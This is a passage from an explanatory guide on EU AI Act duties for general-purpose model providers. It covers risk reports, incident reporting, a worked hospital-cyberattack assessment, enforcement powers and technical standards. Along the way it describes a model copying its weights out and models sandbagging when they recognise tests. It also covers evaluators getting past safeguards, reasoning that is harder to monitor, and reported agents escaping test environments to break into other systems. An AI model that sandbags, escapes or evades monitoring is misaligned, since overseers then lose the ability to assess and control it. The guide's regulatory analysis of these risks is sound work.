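The company summarises its assessment of each model in a safety and security model report, which it must normally send to the AI Office by the time of release. The report explains why the risks are acceptable, how large the safety margins are and what would make this reasoning fail. It also contains the relevant test results and at least five random samples of input and output from each relevant evaluation, so that the Office can judge whether the scoring was fair.

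A company acting in good faith may send the full report up to 15 business days late if it first sends an interim version. It must generally update the report every six months for its most capable models, and sooner if new evidence undermines the report's conclusions.

Commitment 8 divides responsibility for systemic risk into four roles. In the Californian company, the arrangement might look like this:

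| Role | Who could hold it |
|---|---|
| Oversight | A risk committee of the board |
| Ownership: managing the risk | The head of research |
| Support and monitoring | A chief risk officer who does not run research or products |
| Assurance: checking that the process works | The head of internal audit |

The chief risk officer's independence matters because the head of research has a strong reason to release the model. The European Commission's October 2026 report on Commitment 8 concentrates on this division of roles, where the Commission found the greatest need for clarification. The report also covers the requirements to give people in these roles enough staff, money, information and computing power, and to promote a healthy risk culture. Its guiding principles include proportionality and the principle that a legal rule should have a practical effect. A small company could therefore argue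 for a simpler structure, but appointing a risk officer who never sees the test results should not be enough.

The company must keep detailed records of its evaluations and safeguards for at least ten years after release. It only has to publish summaries of its framework and model reports as far as necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and it may remove sensitive information. Outsiders may therefore see much less than the AI Office does.

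### Deadlines for reporting serious incidents

The deadline for a company's initial report depends on the harm and runs from the day the company learns that its model was involved. A reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough to trigger the deadline.

| Deadline | Type of incident | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 2 days | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | Attackers use the model to destroy equipment at a power station |
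| 5 days | Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's weights | A model copies its weights to an outside server |
| 10 days | Death | A patient dies after a medical tool built on the model recommends the wrong dose |
| 15 days | Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights | A fault in the model makes the Lisbon tool reject qualified applicants because of their ethnicity |

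Suppose the Californian company learns on 3 March that someone has stolen its model's weights. It must send an initial report by 8 March and an update at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, so the first update is due by 5 April. If it resolves the incident on 20 April, its final report is due by 19 June. It must keep the records for at least five years.

Reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. The company also has to look for incidents, for example in news reports and research papers, and tell customers how to report them.

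The Code covers some events that may not count as serious incidents under the Act. The Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI *system* that leads to one of several listed harms, and the list does not mention cybersecurity breaches. A company that had not signed the Code could argue that it need not report a model's escape from a test environment if the escape harmed nobody. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that an incident OpenAI disclosed to the AI Office in 2026 was reportable, but that future incidents may not be.

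### A worked example: attacks on hospitals

Suppose the Californian company is assessing cyber offence. In one of its scenarios, a gang with basic computer skills uses the model to break into a hospital's network, encrypt the patient records and demand a ransom. The figures below are invented, but the steps follow the Code.

The company has defined three tiers, based on what the model can do without safeguards.

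| Tier | Capability | Company's rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Helps skilled attackers work faster | Release with ordinary monitoring |
| 2 | Breaks into lightly defended networks in at least 20% of attempts | Release only if safeguards keep the success rate below 2% |
| 3 | Breaks into well-defended networks in at least 20% of attempts | Do not release |

The company's own testers remove the model's refusals and try it once on each of 60 simulated hospital networks with light defences. It breaks into 6 of them, or 10%. With so few attempts, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 5% to 20%.

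Customers also got about 1.5 times the performance from the company's previous model that its testers did, so the company multiplies the top of the range by 1.5, which gives 30%. This puts the model in tier 2, even though its measured success rate was half the threshold.

Outside evaluators then spend 20 business days building better tools for the model. With these tools, the model breaks into 15 of the 60 networks, or 25%, with a range of about 16% to 37%. This confirms that it is in tier 2. It fails in all 60 attempts on well-defended networks. Its success rate there is therefore probably below 5%, or 7.5% with the safety margin, so it has not reached tier 3.

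Next, the evaluators test the version the company plans to release, with its refusals and filters in place. They try 150 times to get around these safeguards and succeed once. The measured success rate is 0.7%, but the true rate could plausibly be about 3%, which is above the company's limit.

The company improves its filters and restricts the model's advanced security functions to vetted customers. The evaluators make 400 new attempts as ordinary users and again succeed once. The upper estimate is now about 1.2%, or 1.8% with the safety margin, so the model meets the 2% rule.

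The company still has to estimate the harm. It expects criminals to make between 1,000 and 10,000 attempts a year, with each successful attack costing €0.5 million to €5 million. At a success rate of 1.8%, the annual damage would be between €9 million and €900 million, before subtracting the damage from attacks that would have succeeded without the model. More tests would hardly narrow this range, because most of the uncertainty is about how many attempts criminals will make and how much a successful attack on a hospital will cost.

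The company releases the model through its API and keeps the weights private. In its model report, it commits to reassessing the risk if someone publishes a reliable way around the filters. Another company could reasonably decide not to release the model based on the same figures, because the Code does not set an acceptable amount of damage.

### How an assessment can go wrong

#### Weak elicitation

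If the company had relied on its own testers' 10% success rate and ignored the margin, it would have put the model in tier 1 and released it with ordinary monitoring. The outside evaluators measured more than twice that rate because they used better tools.

Refusals can cause a similar error if testers count them as failures. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) reports that OpenAI counted refusals as successes when it assessed its GPT-6 Astra model. This makes OpenAI less likely to miss a dangerous ability, but it can also make the model look more capable than it is.

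#### A model that recognises the test

A model may notice that it is being tested and deliberately perform badly. If the hospital model recognised 40% of the simulated networks and failed on purpose in those cases, a true success rate of 25% would appear as 15%. The company might then place the model below tier 2. Running more of the same tests would not help, because the model would recognise those too.

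The Code requires signatories to minimise this risk with state-of-the-art methods. Testers can make the simulated networks more realistic, fine-tune the model to perform as well as it can, or read the reasoning it writes before it acts. Reading the reasoning is becoming less dependable for some models. Martino Lena notes that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor but released it anyway, relying mainly on the model's underlying alignment.

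#### A threshold moved afterwards

After seeing the 25% result, the Californian company could raise the threshold for tier 2 to 40%. The Code lets companies update their frameworks and does not expressly forbid such a change. Raising a threshold can be justified, for instance if the simulated networks turn out to be much easier to attack than real ones.

The company must record the date of the change and the reasons for it, and send the new version to the AI Office within five business days. The Office can compare the date of the change with the dates of the tests, but the public may not be able to, because the company can publish a summary instead of the full version. Outside evaluators can protect themselves by asking for the thresholds in writing before they start testing.

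### What companies do in practice

*International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) counted at least 12 companies that had published or announced safety frameworks by November 2025, more than half of them that year. Many of the frameworks did not explicitly connect a model's capabilities to real-world harm. In the hospital example, a company with such a framework would report the 25% success rate but not estimate the number or cost of attacks.

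The same report cites a study of whether companies had kept earlier voluntary promises. The companies did best on watermarking and similar ways to label AI content, and worst on protecting model weights. This finding is from before the Act was enforced, so it may not describe current practice, but it gives the AI Office a reason to check security claims closely.

Companies are now publishing accounts of how they follow the Code. In *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*, Daws (2026) reported in July that OpenAI had explained how its safety work fits the Code. In *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act’s GPAI Code of Practice*, Stelling, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared earlier industry practice with the Code's third draft. A researcher could compare the new accounts with that earlier practice to see what has changed.

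*Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* (2026), by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, found that companies' evaluations of biological risk are hard to compare because their methods, baselines and reporting formats differ. Evaluations have also focused on the version released to the general public, and have covered special access programmes for vetted users less consistently. The hospital example has this weakness, because the final 400 attempts did not test what a dishonest vetted customer could do.

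Outside testing depends partly on companies' choices. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) covered reports in September that the two companies would not give new models to the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. Withholding a model would not in itself break the Code, which lets a company choose any independent, qualified evaluators.

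Assessments may also come too late. The AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warns that rapid progress has outpaced several risk-management practices, especially as some risks now emerge during development. Article 55 covers these risks, and the Code requires quick tests during training, but the Code normally requires the full assessment only before release. By then, a model may have been writing code inside the company for months.

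### Letting providers set their own limits

Martino Lena objects that the Code leaves too many decisions to providers, who choose what to measure and which results are acceptable. They can then present a value judgement as if it were a technical finding. For example, better testing cannot settle whether to accept up to €900 million in damage from hospital attacks, because that is a value judgement.

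There are good reasons not to fix every limit in the Code. The technology changes quickly, and a threshold that suits one model may be easy for another company to meet even if its model is unsafe. The Code also constrains companies' choices by requiring measurable tiers, safety margins and written reasons, which the AI Office can challenge. But a company's limit is difficult to challenge without something to compare it with.

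Limits that look the same can allow different levels of risk. The Californian company's 2% limit applies to each attempt. At that rate, a criminal who made 50 independent attempts would have a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. A 2% limit for each *criminal*, however many times they tried, would be far stricter.

Martino Lena proposes that the AI Office publish a list of the points in a model's development where companies have to make value judgements. Companies would make their own decisions at each point and explain them. GovAI recommends more specific changes for biological risk, including a standard format for reporting how much a model helps people and a named response for each capability threshold.

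GovAI's approach seems the better place to start because the Office needs comparable measurements before it can tell whether one company accepts much more risk than another. A list of value judgements would then help it ask why. Neither proposal would stop a company from choosing a poor limit, so the Office would still have to decide when a limit is too weak to meet Article 55.

### AI agents

An AI agent pursues a goal over many steps with little human supervision, often using tools such as a web browser or email account. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act is poorly suited to agents because it assumes that a product has clear boundaries when it is released, that its risks stay fairly stable and that each company involved has a clear role.

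Suppose the Lisbon company turns its screening tool into an agent that searches for candidates online, writes to them and arranges interviews. If the agent starts sending candidates' private details to other employers, each company may lack information it needs to find the cause, because the Californian company tested the model without this combination of tools and the Lisbon company, which knows the tools, cannot examine the model closely.

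The Code covers agents better than this criticism of the Act might suggest. Testers must give the model tools like those its customers will probably use, and the company must update its model report if new tools materially change what the model can do. Samwald and colleagues also list autonomy, evading oversight and collusion with other models as possible sources of systemic risk. Gardhouse and colleagues themselves credit the Code with requiring extensive measures against misuse, which they say gets little attention in the Act.

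These rules still depend on what the model's provider knows or can foresee. The Code requires the Californian company to monitor the model inside its own products, but to describe other companies' products only as far as it knows about them. It could learn more by asking customers which tools their agents use, and it could report near misses back to them. That would help with common combinations of tools, though an agent can still face a situation that nobody tested.

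## How the AI Office investigates and enforces

The duties on providers of general-purpose models applied for a year before anyone could enforce them. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to investigate and fine these providers. It has exclusive jurisdiction over the rules on models and delegates the work to the AI Office (Orrick, 2024). A Polish or Portuguese authority therefore cannot fine the Californian company over its model, but it can ask the Commission to act.

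| Power | What the Commission can do | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Article 91: information | Request the provider's documentation and other information | It needs the information to assess compliance |
| Article 92: evaluation | Test the model, itself or through independent experts | The information is insufficient, or it is investigating a systemic risk |
| Article 93: measures | Require the provider to comply, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model | The measure is necessary and appropriate |
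| Article 101: fines | Fine the provider | The provider acted intentionally or negligently |

The Commission does not have to use these powers in order. For example, it can fine a company for a misleading answer without testing its model.

### From a question to a recall

Suppose the AI Office doubts the Californian company's assessment of attacks on hospitals. It could ask for the records of all 60 simulated attacks, the tools the testers used and the reasoning behind the safety margin. Under *Article 91* of the AI Act, the request must state its legal basis and purpose, the information required and the deadline. The Office may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the company, which can help both sides work out what records exist.

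If the answers leave doubts, the Office can evaluate the model after consulting the AI Board. An evaluation might show that the model can also break into well-defended networks. The Commission could then require stronger filters or take the model off the market. The company might offer to limit the model's security functions to vetted customers, and the Commission could make that promise binding and close the case.

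A recall works much better for a model behind an API than for one that people have already downloaded.

Article 93 lets the Commission require measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54, but oddly does not mention Article 55, which contains the duties on systemic risk. The Commission can order a company to reduce a systemic risk only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". If the Californian company's risk assessment were poor but nobody had evaluated its model, the Commission could fine the company for breaching Article 55 but would find it harder to order specific improvements. Article 93 does not require an evaluation before a recall, though a recall without one would be difficult to defend as proportionate.

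### What access the Commission can demand

Article 92 mentions access through APIs and "further appropriate technical means", including source code. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August, says what this can include:

- API access
- internal access, up to everything the company's own employees have
- source code
- model weights
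- the infrastructure that hosts the model
- the ability to inspect and change the system's state while using the model

Each kind of access suits different questions. Evaluators could use the API to repeat the hospital tests on the version that customers use. Internal access might let them test a version that does not refuse requests. If they had the weights, they could fine-tune the model to check whether it had deliberately failed earlier tests. The regulation does not define "system state", which could mean the model's stored context or perhaps its internal calculations.

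The Commission must specify what access it wants and by when. The access must also suit the purpose of the evaluation, so the Commission would struggle to justify demanding a model's weights to check whether a company has a copyright policy. It can also set minimum connection speeds, so that a company cannot offer a connection too slow for thousands of test runs.

#### Switching off the logs

The Commission may require a company to disable logging that could record the Commission's use of the model, as far as needed to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. A company that could read the evaluators' prompts would learn which scenarios they were testing. It could then fix the weaknesses those scenarios revealed and leave similar ones unfixed.

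But companies also use logs to detect theft. If an attacker took over an evaluator's account while logging was off, the company might not notice that its model weights were being stolen. The company could still record who connected and how much data they moved, but not the prompts or answers. The regulation allows for this because it lets the Commission switch off only as much logging as necessary.

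### Urgent measures and the right to reply

The Commission can impose fines only through formal proceedings, but it can request information, test models and require measures before opening them. A company that has received a request for information is therefore not necessarily facing proceedings.

In urgent cases, the Commission can also order interim measures before proceedings open. It needs initial evidence of an infringement and a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. Suppose someone publishes a reliable way around the Californian company's filters and criminals start using the model to attack hospitals. The Commission could order the company to suspend access in the EU while it investigates.

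The power to take interim measures may be open to challenge, because the European Commission created it in an implementing regulation and Articles 91 to 93 and 101 of the Act do not mention it. A company could argue that the Commission added a power the legislators had not given it. Article 94 also gives providers the right under EU product-safety law to be heard before the authority takes a measure, normally with at least ten working days to respond. In an emergency the authority may act first, but must then hear the company as soon as possible and review the measure.

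Before it can fine the company, the Commission must send it the preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply of up to 50 pages, plus annexes of evidence. Twenty-one days is short for a technical dispute. Under the Code of Practice, 20 business days, or four weeks, is appropriate for most model evaluations, so the Californian company could not normally run a new one in 21 days. It can ask for more time if it gives reasons before the deadline.

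The company can also see the evidence against it, but only after it receives the findings. It gets the documents the findings cite, with other people's secrets removed. Its outside lawyers and technical experts can usually see the rest of the file unredacted, except for the authorities' internal papers, but may not show it to the company. The experts cannot be company employees, and they must tell the Commission if they join the company or a competitor within three years of the investigation. Researchers may want to consider this before accepting such work.

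The Commission has five years to impose a fine. If the infringement was continuing, the five years start when it ends. Each request for information restarts the period, up to a total of ten years, with extra time if the matter goes to court. For example, if an infringement ended in March 2027 and the Commission sent a request for information in March 2030, it could impose a fine until March 2035.

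### How large a fine can be

The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the maximum fine for model providers at 3% of their worldwide annual turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The table compares the Californian company, assuming a turnover of €20 billion, with a start-up that trains its own model.

| | Californian company | Start-up |
|---|---|---|
| Worldwide turnover | €20 billion | €40 million |
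| 3% of turnover | €600 million | €1.2 million |
| Fixed amount | €15 million | €15 million |
| Maximum fine | €600 million | €15 million |
| Maximum as a share of turnover | 3% | 37.5% |

The fixed amount sets the maximum fine for any provider with a turnover below €500 million. For small companies that sell AI systems, the maximum is instead the *lower* of the two figures. If the start-up sold a high-risk hiring tool and broke the rules for it, its maximum fine would be €1.2 million. Article 101 has no such exception for small companies that provide models, and the Omnibus did not add one.

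These are upper limits, and the Commission must consider how serious the infringement was, how long it lasted and whether the fine is proportionate. A fine of 37.5% of turnover for a late document would almost certainly be disproportionate. Companies can also challenge a fine in the Court of Justice, which may cancel, reduce or increase it.

Mishcon de Reya's *Article 101 Fines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* lists several grounds for a fine besides breaches of the duties themselves. A company may be fined if it fails to comply with a request for information, gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers, refuses access to its model, or ignores a requested measure. The Californian company could therefore be fined for hiding a failed test even if its model turned out to be safe.

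### Systems built on a provider's own model

The AI Office's exclusive competence under the amended Article 75 extends to systems that one company built on a model developed by another company in the same group. It also covers systems that form part of a very large online platform or search engine, whoever made the model.

The European Parliament and Council left four kinds of system based on a provider's own model to national authorities:

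- systems related to products under EU safety law, such as medical devices
- systems for critical infrastructure
- certain systems provided by police, border authorities and financial institutions
- systems for the administration of justice

If the Californian company sold its own CV-screening tool to the Polish supermarket, the AI Office would supervise the company and a Polish authority would supervise the supermarket. If the company used the tool to hire its own staff, the Office would supervise that use too.

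A national authority that suspects the tool breaks the law has to send the AI Office a reasoned request. The Office then has up to four months to decide whether to use its powers. This arrangement prevents 27 authorities from reaching different conclusions about the same product, but an applicant in Poland may wait much longer for an answer than if the local authority could act alone.

The Office's powers over systems are partly stronger than its powers over models. When investigating systems, it can enter a company's premises, copy data, question staff and seal rooms. Mishcon de Reya's *Section 5*, which lists the articles on supervising model providers, contains no inspection power. The Office can inspect only premises in the EU, so this power would be of little use if the Californian company kept its engineers and servers in California.

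For AI systems, the Office can also impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover until a company complies. With an annual turnover of €20 billion, the Californian company could owe about €2.7 million a day. The implementing regulation also mentions such payments for model providers, but Article 101 sets no rate for them.

For now, the Office will mostly use these powers to enforce the prohibitions and transparency duties, because the high-risk duties do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

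### Complaints and whistleblowers

The AI Office has opened a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a separate channel for downstream providers, according to Mätzler. These matter because a company's documentation may not include what its customers or employees know.

Article 89 gives downstream providers a right to complain about a model's provider. Suppose the Californian company refuses to tell the Lisbon company about a known bias in its model. In its complaint, the Lisbon company must identify the provider's point of contact, describe the facts, name the rules it thinks the provider broke and explain why. It could attach its own test results, such as rankings that changed when it altered only the names on CVs. If the Commission opens proceedings because of the complaint and later wants to close them without a fine, it must first let the Lisbon company comment.

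Researchers and rightsholders do not have this right unless they are also downstream providers, but they can still submit evidence. Their submissions, too, are easier to act on if they identify the duty at issue and include a test that others can repeat, rather than making a general allegation.

Employees can report what outsiders cannot see, such as an evaluation that management left out of a model report. Staff in California may hesitate, because the EU's whistleblower directive probably does not protect them.

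### What the AI Office has done so far

The AI Office's new powers took effect just after two serious incidents. In the summer of 2026, AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic reached the internet during tests and broke into other organisations' systems. On 31 July, two days before enforcement began, senior Commission officials said developers should have tools to monitor their systems for security risks (Asharq Al-Awsat, *EU Says Necessary to Monitor High Risk AI Systems*, 2026).

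On 24 August, the Office sent its first formal requests for information, which covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright. Providers of models with systemic risk also had to answer questions about Article 55. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, did not tell Euractiv which companies had received the requests.

Mätzler notes that the document was less simple than its title, "Simple request for information", suggested. The title may also mislead providers about whether they have to answer. Under the new rules for AI *systems*, a company may decline a "simple request" but must not give false information if it replies. For models, Articles 91 and 101 do not distinguish simple requests from other requests, and Article 101 allows fines for failing to comply with a request. Ignoring one would therefore be a considerable risk for a model provider.

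The Commission sharpened its tone in September, when its spokesman Thomas Regnier said providers should "get their house in order" and pointed out that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026) observes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had not previously mentioned a recall publicly in connection with specific incidents.

By 12 October, the Commission was demanding answers from OpenAI and Anthropic about the risks of their models, according to Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026). The AI Office had found the documents that the companies disclosed voluntarily insufficient, as Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) recounts from Euronews' reporting. Uuk lists what the Commission wanted to know:

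- how many incidents there had been
- where they had affected the EU
- how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices
- whether new frontier models were becoming technically harder to monitor

On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic, and that these could open that month or in January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was "currently assessing the replies" (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

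### Whether the Act covers incidents during testing

Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers models that escape from a test environment, as Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the same question. The main obstacle to applying the Act is the exemption in Article 2(8) for work done before release, since both lab incidents happened during tests.

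People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. Article 55 gives this view some support because it expressly covers systemic risks from *developing* a model. If the exemption applied to everything that happens before release, that word would have little effect.

The answer may depend on which model each agent used. If an agent ran on a new version of a model that was already on sale in the EU, the Commission would treat both versions as one model, and the provider could hardly claim that the model had not reached the market. If the model came from a new training run and the provider had not yet sold it, the exemption would be a much better defence.

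The exception for testing "in real-world conditions" covers planned trials, so it doesn't help the Commission when an agent reaches the internet because someone misconfigured a simulation.

The Commission could avoid part of this dispute by investigating the companies' released models instead. An escape during testing can reveal weak monitoring or security that also affects models on the market. If the Commission based its case on those weaknesses, it would not have to prove that the Act covers the test itself, but it would need evidence that the same weaknesses affected the released models.

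### Whether the Office can check what it is told

Most of what the AI Office knows about a model comes from the model's provider. Even when the Office requests information, it gets only the provider's answers, though the threat of a fine gives the provider a reason to be accurate.

The November open letter asking EU leaders to build the capacity to verify providers' claims came from three non-profits: The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain. Two members of the European Parliament and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell also signed it. According to Uuk, the signatories also want the Commission to follow its questions with evaluations and, where necessary, fines and removal from the market.

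The AI Office would find it hard to verify how much compute a developer used to train a model. Suppose a developer reports 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just below the threshold for systemic risk. The Office could estimate the figure from the hardware, but without the developer's utilisation logs its highest estimate would be three times its lowest. Even with the logs, it would need a way to check that they covered every training run.

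If the Office's evaluators measure a higher success rate than the Californian company reported, the reason may be that they used better tools. They would have to repeat the company's original test before they could call its answer misleading. That requires the exact prompts, software and model version, so the Office should ask for these early.

#### Staff and money

The Omnibus requires the EU to give the AI Office "adequate resources", subject to the normal budget procedure. In a recital, the European Parliament and Council add that these resources should include enough permanent staff with in-depth technical expertise. Neither provision sets a number of posts or a minimum budget, so it is hard to show that the EU has failed to meet the requirement. The Office has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing.

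As a rough estimate of the workload, suppose ten providers each release two models with systemic risk a year and the Office tests every model for the four main risks. That makes 80 evaluations a year. If each takes one specialist team 20 working days, the total is 1,600 working days, or full-time work for about seven teams. The Office would also need people to read model reports, handle complaints and supervise AI systems.

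The AI Office could test selectively, concentrating on models with unusual results or narrow safety margins and adding a few random checks so that no provider could assume its claims would go unexamined. Random checks are particularly useful because a provider that knew what would trigger an evaluation could write its report to avoid one.

#### The Commission and the companies

The Commission denies that it is enforcing the Act only on paper. Regnier said in September that the Act was "fully enforced", and Virkkunen told a summit in Dublin in October that the Commission was ready "to take all necessary steps", as Bot Mutiny reports. The Commission sent its first requests within about three weeks of gaining the power to do so. But the spokesperson's December statement indicates that, about five months after OpenAI disclosed its incident, the Commission had still not gone beyond asking OpenAI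 and Anthropic questions.

Some of that delay is reasonable, because the Commission had no enforcement powers when the first incidents became public, and a decision based on incomplete evidence could fail in court. But if an investigation is slow, the company may replace the model before the Commission reaches a conclusion, and evaluators may then have to reconstruct a version that nobody uses any more. The Commission could reduce this problem by using its first request to ask companies to preserve the relevant versions and logs. Article 75a expressly allows the AI Office to order this for AI systems, but the Act contains no equivalent for models.

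Providers have reasons to be cautious about closer checks. They may have to expose weights worth billions of euros to people outside the company, possibly with some of their usual logging switched off. The research exemption also leaves them unsure which internal experiments the Commission can examine. Mätzler, whose firm represents providers, describes the Office's approach before August as very cooperative. Providers now have to treat their conversations with the Office as possible evidence against them, which may make some less willing to volunteer information about near misses.

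## How technical standards under the Act are written, and how to take part

From December 2027, the Lisbon company will have to show that its screening tool is accurate and robust enough, but the Act gives no figures or test methods for either. Harmonised standards should supply them. Under Article 40, once the Commission cites a harmonised standard in the Official Journal, systems that meet it are presumed to conform to the requirements it covers. So far the Commission has cited one for the AI Act, EN 18286 on quality management.

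The European Committee for Standardization (CEN) and its electrotechnical counterpart, CENELEC, write these standards. Both are private organisations whose members are the national standards bodies of 34 countries, such as DIN in Germany. Their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, drafts the standards.

### One standard from request to citation

EN 18286 sets out how a provider should run a quality management system, meaning the procedures, records and responsibilities that keep each version of a product in line with the law. *The first draft AI Act standard for public consultation*, by the law firm CMS, describes how the draft turned Article 17 of the Act into "shall" clauses that a company can implement and an auditor can check.

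The work began in May 2023, when the Commission sent CEN and CENELEC a request, M/593. Parliament and Council were still negotiating the Act. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025), M/613, replaced M/593 with a version that matched the final law.

The draft went to public enquiry on 30 October 2025 and failed. The European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) reports that too few national bodies voted in favour, and that those in favour represented too small a share of the population. The enquiry also produced 1,288 comments. The project editor proposed a reply to each, and experts who disagreed could ask for reconsideration at a five-day meeting in London in March.

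CEN and CENELEC adopted the revised standard on 12 July 2026, and the Commission cited it on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. The whole process took almost three years and five months.

| Stage | Date for EN 18286 | Who can comment | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | May 2023, replaced June 2025 | Standards bodies, the AI Board and EU-funded stakeholder organisations | The Commission, with a committee of member states; CEN and CENELEC may refuse |
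| Drafting | Until October 2025 | Experts from national bodies; liaison organisations | The working group, by consensus |
| Public enquiry | 30 October 2025 to 22 January 2026 | Anyone in a member country; liaison organisations | National bodies vote |
| Revision | Early 2026 | Experts in the working group | The working group |
| Final approval | July 2026 | As a rule, editorial corrections only | National bodies |
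| Assessment and citation | 14 October 2026 | No public comment stage | The Commission |

Every harmonised standard must contain an Annex Z, which matches its clauses to the articles of the Act. A provider should read the annex first, because the presumption of conformity applies only to the requirements the standard covers.

Even for EN 18286, it is slightly uncertain how far the presumption extends. Article 40(1) grants it for the requirements in Section 2 of Chapter III, which include Articles 9 to 15, but the duty to have a quality management system, Article 17, is in Section 3. The text that the Omnibus added to Article 40(2) implies that standards can give a presumption for both sections. An authority would be unlikely to disregard EN 18286, but a cautious provider would still keep its own evidence that it meets Article 17.

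### Where each standard stands

M/613 covers ten subjects. *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), from Luxembourg's standards portal, Portail Qualité, lists the main drafts as they stood in July. The prefix "prEN" marks a draft European standard. CEN's *prEN 18229-1* (2026) gives the date when the enquiry on logging began, and CEN's *prEN 18282* (2026) gives the date for cybersecurity. DIN (2026) gives the German comment period for risk management.

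| Subject | Article | Document | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk management | 9 | prEN 18228 | Enquiry draft of May 2026; German comment period ended 11 November |
| Data quality and governance | 10 | prEN 18284 on datasets, prEN 18283 on bias | In development in July |
| Logging | 12 | prEN 18229-1 | Enquiry began 28 May |
| Transparency to deployers | 13 | prEN 18229-2 | In development in July |
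| Human oversight | 14 | prEN 18229-3 | In development in July |
| Accuracy | 15(3) | Number unclear | Draft almost ready for the Commission in February |
| Robustness | 15(4) | Number unclear | Same draft as accuracy |
| Cybersecurity | 15(5) | prEN 18282 | Enquiry began in May; German comment period ended 15 July |
| Quality management | 17 | EN 18286 | Published in July, cited 14 October |
| Conformity assessment | 43 | prEN 18285 | In development in July |

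In February, prEN 18229 had two parts, the second covering accuracy and robustness. By July the committee had reorganised the series, and Luxembourg's list of major projects included no general standard on either subject. The draft may continue under another number. For now, the Lisbon company has the least guidance on accuracy and robustness, the subjects for which it most needs test methods.

In the three weeks to 20 November, CEN-CENELEC announced no new standards for the AI Act. It did announce standards for drones, electric boats and the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products. The Cyber Resilience Act standards may still help some AI providers, because under Article 42(3), which the Omnibus added, a high-risk system that meets that Act's conditions also counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements.

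### Why the standards are late

Standards usually take three to five years to write, but CEN-CENELEC's *Status of JTC 21 Activities in Response of the Standardization Request* shows that the committee planned to finish in two. The committee also had to begin before the law was final. By September 2024, CEN and CENELEC were reporting significant delays. The Commission accepted in M/613 that the subject was "technically complex and novel".

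The committee could not simply adopt existing international standards, because the Act concerns risks to people's health, safety and rights, while many management standards concern risks to the organisation itself. ISO/IEC 42001, for example, covers how an organisation manages AI, and ETUC notes that nobody intends to harmonise it under the Act. ETUC's September 2024 newsletter reports that JTC 21 declined to develop two key standards jointly with the international bodies. That gave Europe more control over the content but meant more drafting.

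Sources disagree on the deadline. M/613 gives 31 August 2025, only ten weeks after the Commission adopted it, while the Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025) gives August 2026. The request expires on 28 February 2027. The Commission will probably have to extend or replace it, since several drafts are unlikely to be finished by then.

### The fast track and its price

In October 2025, the boards of CEN and CENELEC adopted what CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls an exceptional package of measures. A small group of already active experts would finish the six most delayed drafts, and the working groups would then give final comments. If a draft passed its enquiry, the standard could skip the formal vote. The boards aimed to have the standards by the last quarter of 2026, but the committee will almost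 certainly miss that deadline for most of them.

CMS reports that several committee members warned the fast track could undermine consensus. Under the fast track, if national bodies approve a draft at enquiry, the committee will deal with the comments in the next version of the standard. A comment attached to a yes vote may therefore not affect the first edition, so a researcher who finds a serious flaw should try to persuade the national committee to vote against the draft.

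EN 18286 did not qualify for the shortcut because it failed its enquiry vote. The committee had to work through the objections before publishing, so the failed vote gave the commenters more influence than a narrow pass would have.

### If the standards never come

As a fallback, Article 41 lets the Commission write "common specifications" itself, through an implementing act. A provider that follows them gains the same presumption of conformity.

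The Commission can act only if it has first requested a standard and the standards bodies have refused the request, missed the deadline, departed from the request or dealt inadequately with fundamental rights. There must also be no cited standard on the subject and no prospect of one within a reasonable period.

A missed deadline is easy to prove, but it is harder to argue that no standard is expected while drafts are in public enquiry. That argument will become stronger as December 2027 approaches, particularly for accuracy and robustness. Common specifications also put more pressure on companies than standards do, because a provider that does not follow them must justify that its own solution is at least equivalent.

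The gap already limits how some companies can have their products assessed. Product law may let a manufacturer assess its own product if it has applied harmonised standards. Under the amended Article 43(3), a manufacturer of a high-risk AI product can use that option only if it has also applied standards or common specifications covering *all* the requirements in Section 2. No manufacturer can do that yet, so these companies will need an outside assessor unless more standards are cited.

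#### Products under two laws

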